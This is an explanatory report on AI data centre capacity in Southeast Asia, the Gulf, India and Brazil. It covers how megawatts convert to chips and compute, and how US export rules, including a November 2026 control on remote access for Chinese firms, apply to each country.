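# AI data centres in Southeast Asia, the Gulf, India and Brazil: who gets the compute, and how capacity can be tracked

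## What does data centre capacity measure, and who gets the compute?

An AI data centre is a building, or a cluster of neighbouring buildings, that houses chips designed for machine learning. Companies use these sites to train AI models and run them for users, both of which require computing power, or compute. Most of the largest sites are in the United States, but developers are also building large ones in Malaysia and its neighbours, the Gulf, India and Brazil. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks 96 such sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. In November 2026 it ranked a campus in the Malaysian state of Johor fifth by power, behind four American ones.

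The most advanced chips in these places are largely American designs, and the US government licenses their export. For years, Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them in data centres in third countries, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 (the November 2026 rule) restricts such remote access, which means using chips over a network without possessing them. Whether a project in Johor or Abu Dhabi matters, and to whom, therefore depends on how much computing it holds and who uses it. Public announcements are vague about how much computing a project holds and often do not name its users.

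### Why megawatts

Developers state the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), the rate at which it can draw electricity. Epoch AI compares the power draw of a 1,000 MW (1 GW) site to that of about a million American homes.

Megawatts have practical advantages over a count of chips as a measure of capacity. Developers tend to run short of electricity, which grid companies allot in megawatts. Engineers size transformers and chillers to match, often before anyone has chosen the chips, and the building usually outlasts the chips. Outsiders can also find evidence of a site's power capacity, such as cooling units on a roof or a permit for diesel generators, whereas chip orders are private contracts.

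A megawatt figure alone is still ambiguous, because it may refer to IT power or facility power. IT power is the electricity that a data centre can deliver to its servers, network switches and storage. Facility power also includes the electricity used for cooling, power conversion and the building itself. Dividing facility power by IT power gives the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A site with a PUE of 1.0 would use no electricity for cooling. Together, the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

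Operators usually publish PUE as an average over the year, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Planners need the peak PUE, at full load on a hot afternoon, which is higher. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak of 1.2 at hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 elsewhere, unless there is evidence for another number. Climate also affects PUE. w.media's *Empyrion Digital launches 200MW data center in Johor* reports design targets of below 1.3 for the liquid-cooled parts of one tropical campus and below 1.4 for the air-cooled parts. Values under 1.2 in a hot country are somewhat doubtful until an operator has measured them.

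Both kinds of power are maximums. Sites sometimes sit idle or stop for maintenance, so average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. An estimate of a site's size based on its electricity bill will therefore differ from one based on its building permit.

### Operational, under construction, planned

A megawatt figure also needs a label showing whether the capacity is operational, under construction or planned. Planned capacity ranges from projects with permits and a grid contract to those that have only been announced in a press release. "Pipeline" usually means everything not yet operational, so a pipeline total counts a megawatt in a half-finished building the same as one that has only been announced.

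DayOne Nusajaya, the Johor campus that ranks fifth, shows how much the stage matters. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts its operational IT power at 50 MW at the end of 2024 and 240 MW in January 2026, when four more buildings were under construction. Epoch AI now lists 473 MW as operational. It inferred the latest increase from the state of those four buildings in April 2026, allowing three months to finish them and another three to bring them to full capacity. Part of the 473 MW is therefore counted as operational because its forecast date has passed. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has published a meter reading.

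Planned capacity is even less certain. Empyrion's Johor campus has a headline capacity of 200 MW, but w.media puts the initial allocation from the national grid company at 145 MW. Some trade directories try to grade this uncertainty. Baxtel's *Epoch Digital*, an entry for another Johor project, has separate categories for prospective capacity, land held in reserve and projects in doubt. Most published totals don't make these distinctions, which is one reason totals for the same market differ.

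### An AI megawatt and a cloud megawatt

Before the AI boom, most large data centres ran websites, company databases, payments and video. Such a site may have as much IT power as an AI site but be of little use for AI.

Power density is the main obstacle to using older data centres for large-scale AI. Servers stand in racks about the size of a wardrobe. An ordinary company rack draws 3–10 kW, according to *2.3 Power and Cooling Requirements*, an exam study guide that is a weak source but good enough for the order of magnitude. Nvidia's recent AI racks draw 130–140 kW. A hall with 100 MW of IT power could therefore hold at least 10,000 ordinary racks, or about 700 of Nvidia's. The density of Nvidia's racks is far beyond what traditional air cooling can handle, according to *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* (2025) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Operators therefore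 have to bring liquid to the chips, which requires new plumbing in an older hall. Epoch AI leaves the three oldest buildings at DayOne Nusajaya out of its count for a similar reason, since reports described only the later phase as fit for large-scale AI computing.

The load also behaves differently, because thousands of chips work in step during a training run. Technology Magazine's *Nvidia GB300 NVL72 Ensures Consistent Data Centre AI Power* reports that power use jumps when a job begins, swings quickly while it runs and drops abruptly at the end. Conventional power stations can take up to 90 minutes to respond to such changes, and Nvidia has added energy storage and power caps to its racks to smooth them out.

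AI companies can also choose more freely where to build data centres. Stock exchanges and gaming companies need very short delays between their servers and their users, which used to tie data centres to big cities. When a language model is being trained, no user is waiting for a response, as Fortune (2025) noted in its account of the boom in the Malaysian state of Johor. Cheap land and available power can therefore matter more than distance, which largely explains why American and Chinese companies became interested in Johor.

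A country's total data centre capacity in megawatts is an upper limit on its AI capacity. In places with an established cloud industry, AI capacity is probably well below that limit.

### From chips to megawatts

The conversion between chips and megawatts is simple enough to do by hand. For example, the partners in Stargate UAE, a project in Abu Dhabi, have given a figure of 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for its first phase. IT Business Net's press release *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) uses 140 kW per rack and a PUE of 1.18.

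For an NVIDIA GB300 rack, 140 kW is a fair planning value, though slightly high for steady running. Each rack has 72 GPUs, the chips that do the AI arithmetic, according to NVIDIA's specification. TrendForce gives 130–140 kW for the rack, and the server maker Lenovo rates its own version at 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW.

At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,390 racks. At 140 kW each, the racks draw 194 MW, and at a PUE of 1.18 the facility needs about 229 MW.

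This sum leaves something out. IT power includes the switches that connect the racks, the storage and the machines that manage the whole, and these stand largely outside the 1,390 racks. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover them, which raises the IT power to 222 MW. An independent check supports the higher figure. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for the slightly less power-hungry GB200, allows 1.2 MW for a unit of eight racks with their networking and storage. On that basis 100,000 GB200 chips need 208 MW. The same 100,000 GB300 chips can therefore appear under quite different megawatt figures:

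| For 100,000 GB300 chips | Chip racks only | With switches, storage and management |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 194 MW | 222 MW |
| Facility power at a PUE of 1.18 | 229 MW | 262 MW |
| Facility power at a PUE of 1.4 | 272 MW | 310 MW |

The spread is just as wide in the other direction. An announcement of "200 MW" with no further detail could mean 103,000 chips if it refers to IT power and excludes the network, or 64,000 if it refers to facility power at a site with a PUE of 1.4.

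Strictly, a GB300 is a module that joins two GPUs to one ordinary processor, so "100,000 GB300s" might mean 200,000 GPUs. Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually mean single GPUs when they quote such numbers for the previous generation. They must mean single GPUs here too, because the power figure is too low for 200,000 GPUs, which would need about 390 MW for the racks alone.

### From megawatts to computing power

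Chip counts do not compare well across generations either, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the leading AI chip of 2023) with the same computing power. Epoch AI bases the conversion on peak speed in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which, to its knowledge, developers use for most frontier training. An H100 peaks at 1.979 quadrillion operations per second. Nvidia lists 5 quadrillion for the GPU in the GB300, so each one equals about 2.5 H100s. The 100,000 chips come to roughly 253,000 H100-equivalents.

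Epoch AI's database documentation gives a similar example, a sample record for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The record lists 206 MW of IT power, 288 MW of facility power and about 255,000 H100-equivalents when two of the campus's buildings were running.

How many H100s a chip counts as depends on the number format. Nvidia advertises the same chip as 7.5 times an H100, but that figure is based on 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running models better than training them. On that basis, the 100,000 chips would count as 750,000 H100s. In 8-bit integer arithmetic, however, the GB300 rack reaches only a thirtieth of its 8-bit floating-point speed. All of these are theoretical peaks, and real training runs achieve less.

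A megawatt provides more compute each year because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's figures for DayOne Nusajaya imply about 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt in the buildings running at the end of 2024, and about 1,300 in later ones. These ratios are uncertain because Epoch AI estimated which chips the campus uses (H100s, then B300s), but compute per megawatt is clearly rising. A country that doubled its AI megawatts between 2024 and 2026 probably more than doubled its compute.

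### The parties at a site

Even a perfect count of chips would leave open whose they are. Up to seven parties have a stake in a single site.

One company owns a data centre's land and building. An operator, often the same company, keeps the power and cooling running. The chip owner buys the servers. In an arrangement called colocation, it puts them in someone else's building and pays for space, power and cooling, which makes it the operator's tenant. A tenant may also lease the servers along with the space. The final user trains or runs models on the chips and may have no contract with the operator. The host state controls land, permits and the grid connection. A state also licenses the chips, and for Nvidia's products that state is the United States, wherever the building stands.

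At Abilene, it is fairly clear that Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. DayOne, a company headquartered in Singapore, operates the DayOne Nusajaya site in Malaysia, but Epoch AI lists the chip owner as unknown. The site is the fifth largest in the database, with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, and its hardware is worth billions of dollars, yet no owner has been publicly established. Epoch AI names a user for 71 of the 96 sites in the database, and it marks some of those names as only likely or speculative.

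US law can now treat a data centre differently depending on who uses its computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new US authorisation if the site starts to provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, even if the operator stays the same.

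### Three ways to get compute from a site

Governments prefer a national firm to own the chips. YTL Power, a Malaysian company, began operating a site in Johor with Nvidia's GB200 chips in October 2025. Its customers include global hyperscalers, according to w.media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (2025). National ownership gives a country the rent and some say over who gets the capacity, but it does not guarantee that the country's own people will use it.

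Elsewhere a foreign firm builds or leases capacity to serve its own users. For example, *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, lists Microsoft among the companies spending billions of dollars on facilities in Johor. The host country gets construction work, taxes and perhaps faster cloud services, but the foreign firm decides what runs on the machines.

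A customer can also rent the chips from abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large AI systems are available through cloud services, so a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said on the podcast ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. His remark describes the market before the November 2026 rule. A Chinese company that wants to rent on that scale today faces a threshold equal to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than one per cent of the 100,000-chip site in the calculation above.

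## What do US export rules allow in these countries?

The US has introduced a series of export controls since 2022 that treat the host countries quite differently. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil have needed a US licence unless the recipient is an American company. Chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have needed one since 2023, although the US now exempts a list of approved recipients in the UAE. Shipping chips to India does not in itself require a licence. Under the newest control, a data centre in any of these countries needs US permission to rent more than a small amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

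### The controls before November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule relied partly on a limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Manufacturers could evade the limit by understating the speed or selling chips with adjustable speeds, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

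BIS revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The revision extended the licence requirement for advanced chips well beyond China, to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a later rule that let the US government approve individual data centres in advance. Group D:5 lists arms-embargoed countries. Group D:4 lists countries that raise missile technology concerns, which at the time included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, India and Brazil were in none of the three groups.

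The 2023 revision also covered Chinese companies' operations abroad. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needed a licence for advanced chips wherever it wanted to install them. It could not buy H100s for a data centre in Johor without a licence, but it could rent them there from someone else.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a single system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. It sorted countries into three tiers (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). The first had the easiest access, the second had less, and the third had none. Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Gulf states were all in the second tier.

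The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's head of BIS, told officials not to enforce it. BIS promised a replacement, but on 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there would be none and that BIS would write other rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

The older controls stayed in force. The law firm O'Melveny noted in 2025 that exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed US approval. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that exports to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China did too. But Malaysian and Brazilian buyers needed no licence for most of 2025 and 2026, and the boom in Johor happened largely while no licence was required.

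In January 2026 BIS eased its policy on direct sales to China. Until then it presumed it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now reviews applications case by case if the chips fall below certain limits on computing power and memory bandwidth, ship from the United States and meet set conditions. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Johor.

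### The control on renting

BIS announced the November 2026 rule on 15 November and put it into force on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public comment period ended, which runs until 19 January 2027.

In its announcement, BIS (2026) uses "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" for what are usually called AI chips. The new term does not refer to a more capable kind of system, since the rule also counts the software that ranks products in an online shop as an "SI tool". BIS still wrote "AI" in its July 2026 rule on the UAE.

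The first main part of the rule is an end-use control. It covers data centres in any foreign country that give companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance, the US measure of computing power. Suppliers need a licence to export advanced chips or servers, re-export them from a third country or transfer them within one, if they know that the hardware is going to such a data centre. Companies with an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau also count, so the control includes a Chinese firm's Singaporean subsidiary.

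The control also covers data centres run by American companies. An American cloud company can still bring chips into Malaysia for its own use, but it needs a licence to rent a large block of them to ByteDance.

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centres", so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for sites to count as linked. Large cloud companies usually run their sites in roughly this way, so the definition might cover much of a company's regional network. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

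It is less clear whether several small Chinese customers count together. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that all such companies receive at a site or group of linked sites, while National Law Review describes it as access for "a company". WilmerHale's reading seems safer for an operator because it sets a stricter limit.

The control also covers indirect customers, because the computing power need only be "to or for" a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS applies this to a customer from another country who trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Taken literally, this would require a data centre operator in India to know who its tenants' customers are, and few operators do.

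### What suppliers have to find out

Everything above depends on what the supplier knows. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). A supplier must also get information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies or people in China directly or indirectly own or control them.

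The law firms differ slightly on what happens if the data centre will not or cannot answer. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale take the rule to mean that BIS will presume the supplier knew of a violation. National Law Review and Jones Day describe a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve before shipping. Under either reading, the practical advice is to wait for an answer before shipping.

A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient that one will be needed if the chips are later put to a restricted use. Whoever holds the chips at that point must apply for it.

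There is one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. The exception matters to Chinese internet companies, which run large recommender systems for users abroad, but it is narrow. WilmerHale quotes a definition that requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for such purposes and excludes any system that generates new content. A cluster that ranks videos but also trains a language model would not qualify. The arrangement must also be reported to BIS, although the report would be hard to check because the same chips can do both kinds of work.

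### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts, according to a technical note reproduced by the customs firm GOMSA (2026). The note also excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for calculations on sparse matrices, where the chip skips many of the zeros.

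The H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second gives it a TPP of 15,832. The limit of 12 million is equal to just under 758 H100s, so the 758th takes a data centre over it. TechCrunch's figure of about 750 is this number rounded.

Running 758 chips takes little power. At about 680 chips per megawatt, the density of the H100 buildings at DayOne Nusajaya, they need 1.1 MW of IT power. Facility power would be 1.3 MW at a PUE of 1.18 and 1.6 MW at a PUE of 1.4.

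The limit allows fewer chips of newer models. The GB300's 8-bit peak of 5,000 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 40,000, which would allow 300 chips. But its 4-bit peak of 15,000 trillion gives a TPP of 60,000, and the higher value counts, so the limit is 200 chips.

| | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 60,000 |
| Most chips within the limit | 757 | 200 |
| IT power | 1.1 MW | 0.44 MW |
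| Facility power (PUE 1.18–1.4) | 1.3–1.6 MW | 0.5–0.6 MW |

Two hundred GB300s fill less than three racks. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that under the AI Diffusion Rule a company could have exported more than twice as much without a licence, as a low-volume order. Because BIS has fixed the limit in TPP, it will allow fewer chips as each generation becomes more powerful, unless BIS raises it.

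Under the limit, a Chinese start-up can still run a modest service and a university group can train small models, but a Chinese company needs a licence to rent a cluster for a frontier training run. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

Sites that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", in wording that Morrison Foerster quotes, so they mainly risk losing their next delivery of chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition the licence would lift, which leaves the legal position of an operator who changes nothing rather unclear.

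BIS also claims that some of these arrangements needed a licence all along. The November 2023 control covers chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this always included exports on behalf of a Chinese company, such as when the company bought the chips through someone else or would use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. On this reading, an exporter who supplied a data hall in Johor for a single Chinese tenant in 2024 needed a licence, even if a Malaysian company owned every server. BIS asks companies in that position to report themselves.

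Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres "significant but contestable". One reason to contest them is that BIS's own May 2026 guidance on the same licence requirement did not mention remote users and told bona fide data centre operators that they could continue using their chips until further notice.

### Licences for five countries

The second main part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in The Vanguard USA). Diversion means that chips sold to an approved buyer end up with a forbidden one.

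When BIS reviews an application, it weighs US security and foreign policy, the quality of the host country's export controls and how well that country cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review. The last two depend on the host government rather than the company that wants the chips. Malaysia, for example, could improve its companies' chances of approval by policing its data centres more closely.

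No licence is needed if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but the supplier must send BIS a monthly report by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, and the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports could also help the US government track where chips go.

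The exemption gives American companies an advantage in these five markets. If Microsoft and YTL Power, the Malaysian company with GB200s in Johor, order the same servers, only YTL Power's supplier needs a licence. A government that wants a national company to own its chips depends on BIS to approve each purchase, while foreign hyperscalers can keep building. American companies are still subject to the end-use control, so they need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

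BIS gave shipments already in transit on 19 November another 30 days to arrive under the old rules. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman. For countries that tolerate evasion, the Commerce Department has raised the possibility of import restrictions and of adding entities to its trade blacklist.

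### The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India

The law firm Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for the UAE alongside the one for the five other countries, but National Law Review, WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster mention only the five.

The July 2026 rule on the UAE, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), explains most of the difference. In it, BIS moved the UAE from Group D:4 to the favoured Group A:5 but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, except where the final recipient and all users are on an approved list. For the most powerful chips, BIS was enforcing that requirement through a worldwide provision inherited from the AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule removed that provision, so BIS had to name the UAE separately to keep the requirement in force. The UAE provision, though new to the regulations, therefore probably continues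 an existing restriction.

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) reproduces the approved list as it stood in late August. The first of the list's three parts covers the UAE's government agencies, but not its state-owned companies. The second covers the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its cloud business, Core42. The third names eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. An American cloud company outside these eight can therefore receive chips without a licence in Johor but not in Abu Dhabi.

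Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. BIS expects both to have become American companies by then. If they haven't, they must apply again. BIS noted in July that listed companies are still subject to end-use controls. G42 may receive chips without a licence, but it needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

Saudi Arabia remains in Group D:4, so every shipment of advanced chips needs a licence, and the country has no approved list like the UAE's. The November exemption for American recipients covers only the five newly controlled countries. An American company building in Saudi Arabia therefore appears to need a licence, as the Saudi state-backed company Humain does.

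India is the least restricted of these destinations. It has been in Group A:5 since 2018, it is not in D:1, D:4 or D:5, and BIS did not include it among the five. An Indian company can import advanced chips without a destination-based licence, but a Malaysian company no longer can. The end-use control still applies to India.

| Destination | Licence based on destination | Recipients who need none |
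|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the supplier reports monthly |
| UAE | Yes, since November 2023 | Government agencies, G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027, eight US companies and their subsidiaries |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes, since November 2023 | No comparable list |
| India | No | Not applicable |

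### The case for the rule and the dispute over its legal basis

The US government argues that renting a chip provides the same computing power as owning it, so controls on shipments achieve little if a Chinese company can train the same model on the same hardware in a nearby country. BIS says the rule brings remote access into line with the limits on physical exports. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips. The rule came days after a scandal over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that the US government had reportedly wanted to blacklist.

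The argument is sound but limited, and it is somewhat at odds with the January 2026 policy on sales. BIS may now license H200s for export to China, where no foreign operator can switch them off, whereas the operator of a rented chip in Malaysia keeps that control. The difference may matter less in practice, since BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case.

Congress may not have given BIS the power to do this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises controls on exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but renting out computing power moves no item. BIS itself used to advise that cloud computing was a service outside the regulations, a view it held for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

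BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). A Senate version had sponsors from both parties, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new power, and considers it unclear whether the agency has the authority for every part of the rule. There is also a hint of disagreement inside the government in BIS's announcement, where the agency describes its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual.

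BIS has tied the control to the hardware, presumably with this problem in mind. The licence formally covers moving chips to a data centre, not selling computing time. If an operator later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips do not move.

This approach seems fairly secure for new shipments, because BIS has long attached conditions to how buyers use what they import. It looks weaker when an existing data centre keeps serving the same customer on the same chips, because nothing is shipped and the use doesn't change. It also appears to leave out chips inside the United States, such as H100s that a Chinese company rents in Virginia, because they were never exported. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to cover that case.

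An operator in Johor that doubts BIS's authority still has a strong reason to comply, because it will probably buy its next generation of chips from Nvidia. Nvidia will need to know who the operator's customers are before shipping the chips.

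## What is being built in Malaysia and its neighbours?

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no data centres in 2020. By 2024 it had 12, with about 400 MW operational, or about 80% of Malaysia's capacity, according to the *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026) by AMRO, a regional economic research office. Johor's sites averaged 33 MW each, compared with 3 MW in the Klang Valley, the older data centre hub around Kuala Lumpur. Developers have since built much more in Johor, partly for Chinese customers, but the November 2026 rule now makes those customers hard to serve.

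### Why Johor

Singapore banned new large data centres from 2019 to 2022. Companies that wanted to be near its undersea cables and engineers built across the border in Johor instead. Singapore has since approved projects that meet sustainability requirements, but AMRO thinks this approach suits small operators better than hyperscalers and doesn't expect it to draw hyperscalers away from Johor.

Johor had land and cheap electricity. Malaysia's average electricity price in 2024 was the lowest among the five Southeast Asian economies that AMRO compared, although a price revision in July 2025 may have raised data centres' bills by 10–14%. Developers could also build fast. An analyst quoted in a 2025 Nikkei Asia feature, also titled *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, said that Johor had passed 900 MW in three years, while Singapore took 12 to 14 years to reach that level.

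Malaysia also welcomed both American and Chinese investors. In the first nine months of 2026, the United States was its largest foreign investor across all industries, with about RM60 billion (roughly US$15 billion), followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. This neutrality was useful only while the US government allowed AI chips to be exported to Malaysia. The analyst quoted by Nikkei Asia warned in 2025 that companies unsure of getting the chips might finish their data centres and find "no takers".

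### The main campuses

DayOne Nusajaya is the largest, with an estimated 473 MW of operational IT power. DayOne has ten customers in Johor with about 1.4 GW of bookings, according to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*, which draws on the company's prospectus. Some of these bookings are contracts for buildings that don't exist yet. Across all its markets, from Japan to Finland, DayOne had 962 MW operational and 1,328 MW under construction in September 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*. Its largest customer, unnamed in the prospectus but identified by the press as ByteDance, brought in almost 70% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The American company Oracle came second with about 15%.

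AirTrunk, an operator backed by the American investment firm Blackstone, has more than 420 MW of capacity in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper does not say whether this is IT power or facility power, or how much is operational. The total probably includes buildings still under construction.

YTL's Green Data Center Park is in Kulai, a district of Johor. YTL Power hopes its Nvidia chips in Johor will support sovereign AI, meaning systems that a country develops and controls itself. The company also rents space to American hyperscalers.

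Sedenak Tech Park, also in Kulai, covers about 300 hectares and is the largest of Johor's technology parks. It used to house textile factories. Nikkei Asia lists ByteDance, Tencent, Oracle and the Singaporean developer Keppel among the companies moving in. The park has its own high-voltage substation and a plant that supplies recycled water.

American companies both build and rent data centres in Malaysia. Microsoft is building them for its own cloud customers. In 2026, Firmus Grid, an Australian company backed by Nvidia, announced two Malaysian projects that OpenAI is meant to use. Firmus also agreed to rent computing power to Meta across Southeast Asia, according to Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026).

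Announced projects can also be cancelled. The property companies UEM Sunrise and Logos dropped a planned 350 MW data centre in Johor in 2025, a year after announcing it.

### Approvals, electricity and water

By November 2026 Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects, 55 of which were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. To attract developers, the government lets a new company set 60% or 100% of its capital spending against tax, or pay a reduced tax rate of 10% or 15%, depending on the conditions it meets.

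Malaysia's federal guidelines from November 2024 restrict data centres to commercial and industrial land and require buffer zones near homes. A second set covers efficiency, including PUE, and in July 2025 the government added a general framework for coordinating approvals. AMRO considers this approach more systematic than the rules in Indonesia, Thailand or Vietnam. Johor also screens projects, and rejected about 30% of applications between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably.

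Investment figures are a poor guide to what the Malaysian government has approved. Lowyat.NET's *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports 27 approvals in July 2026 worth RM226 billion, mostly in Johor. Malaysia's investment agency counts only RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investment for the first nine months of the year, so the two figures must cover different things.

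Electricity limits how much of this developers can build. In early November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the maximum demand of the 117 projects at about 23.5 GW. Power stations in Peninsular Malaysia, where nearly all the projects are, have a total capacity of about 27 GW. The country expects to add 6–8 GW of gas-fired capacity by 2030 while it phases out coal, so it could not run every approved project at full load. Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, counts 12.3 GW in the pipeline with a secured electricity supply, a more realistic ceiling.

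Some developers reserve more electricity than they need. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators sign large contracts early to lock in the price, because the potential profit can outweigh the penalty for not using the power. In October Johari told Parliament that data centres would have to pay for contracted electricity even if they didn't use it. The requirement should discourage speculative reservations, but it will also hurt an operator that loses a tenant.

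Water is scarce in Johor despite its rainfall because the supply network has not kept up with demand. Each 100 MW of data centre capacity needs around 4.2 million litres a day, according to AMRO. The state is building three water supply facilities and expects the first phase in June 2027. Meanwhile, it has told new applicants to change their cooling or face rejection. Nikkei Asia describes this as a refusal of liquid cooling, which would rule out Nvidia's densest racks. But the state may mean evaporative cooling, since closed-loop liquid cooling can reuse the same water.

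### Malaysia's permit for AI chips

Until mid-2025 Malaysia had no specific control on AI chips. In June 2025 the trade ministry said that AI servers were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 and that data centres could make their own leasing decisions under Malaysian law, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips*. In July 2025 the government began to require a permit to send high-performance US-origin AI chips abroad.

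The permit is aimed at smuggling. It doesn't restrict a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor, because the chips stay there, and officials can't use it to find out who imported them. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of importers, and his ministry is drafting a disclosure law.

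### What followed the November 2026 rule

The Malaysian government told companies to obey the American rule. "If you are not prepared to comply, then you should not operate in Malaysia," Johari said on 18 November, while he was still asking Washington what the licences would cover. On 1 December he urged operators to go ahead with their projects because the rule affected only the most advanced American chips, though those are usually the ones that matter for an AI data centre.

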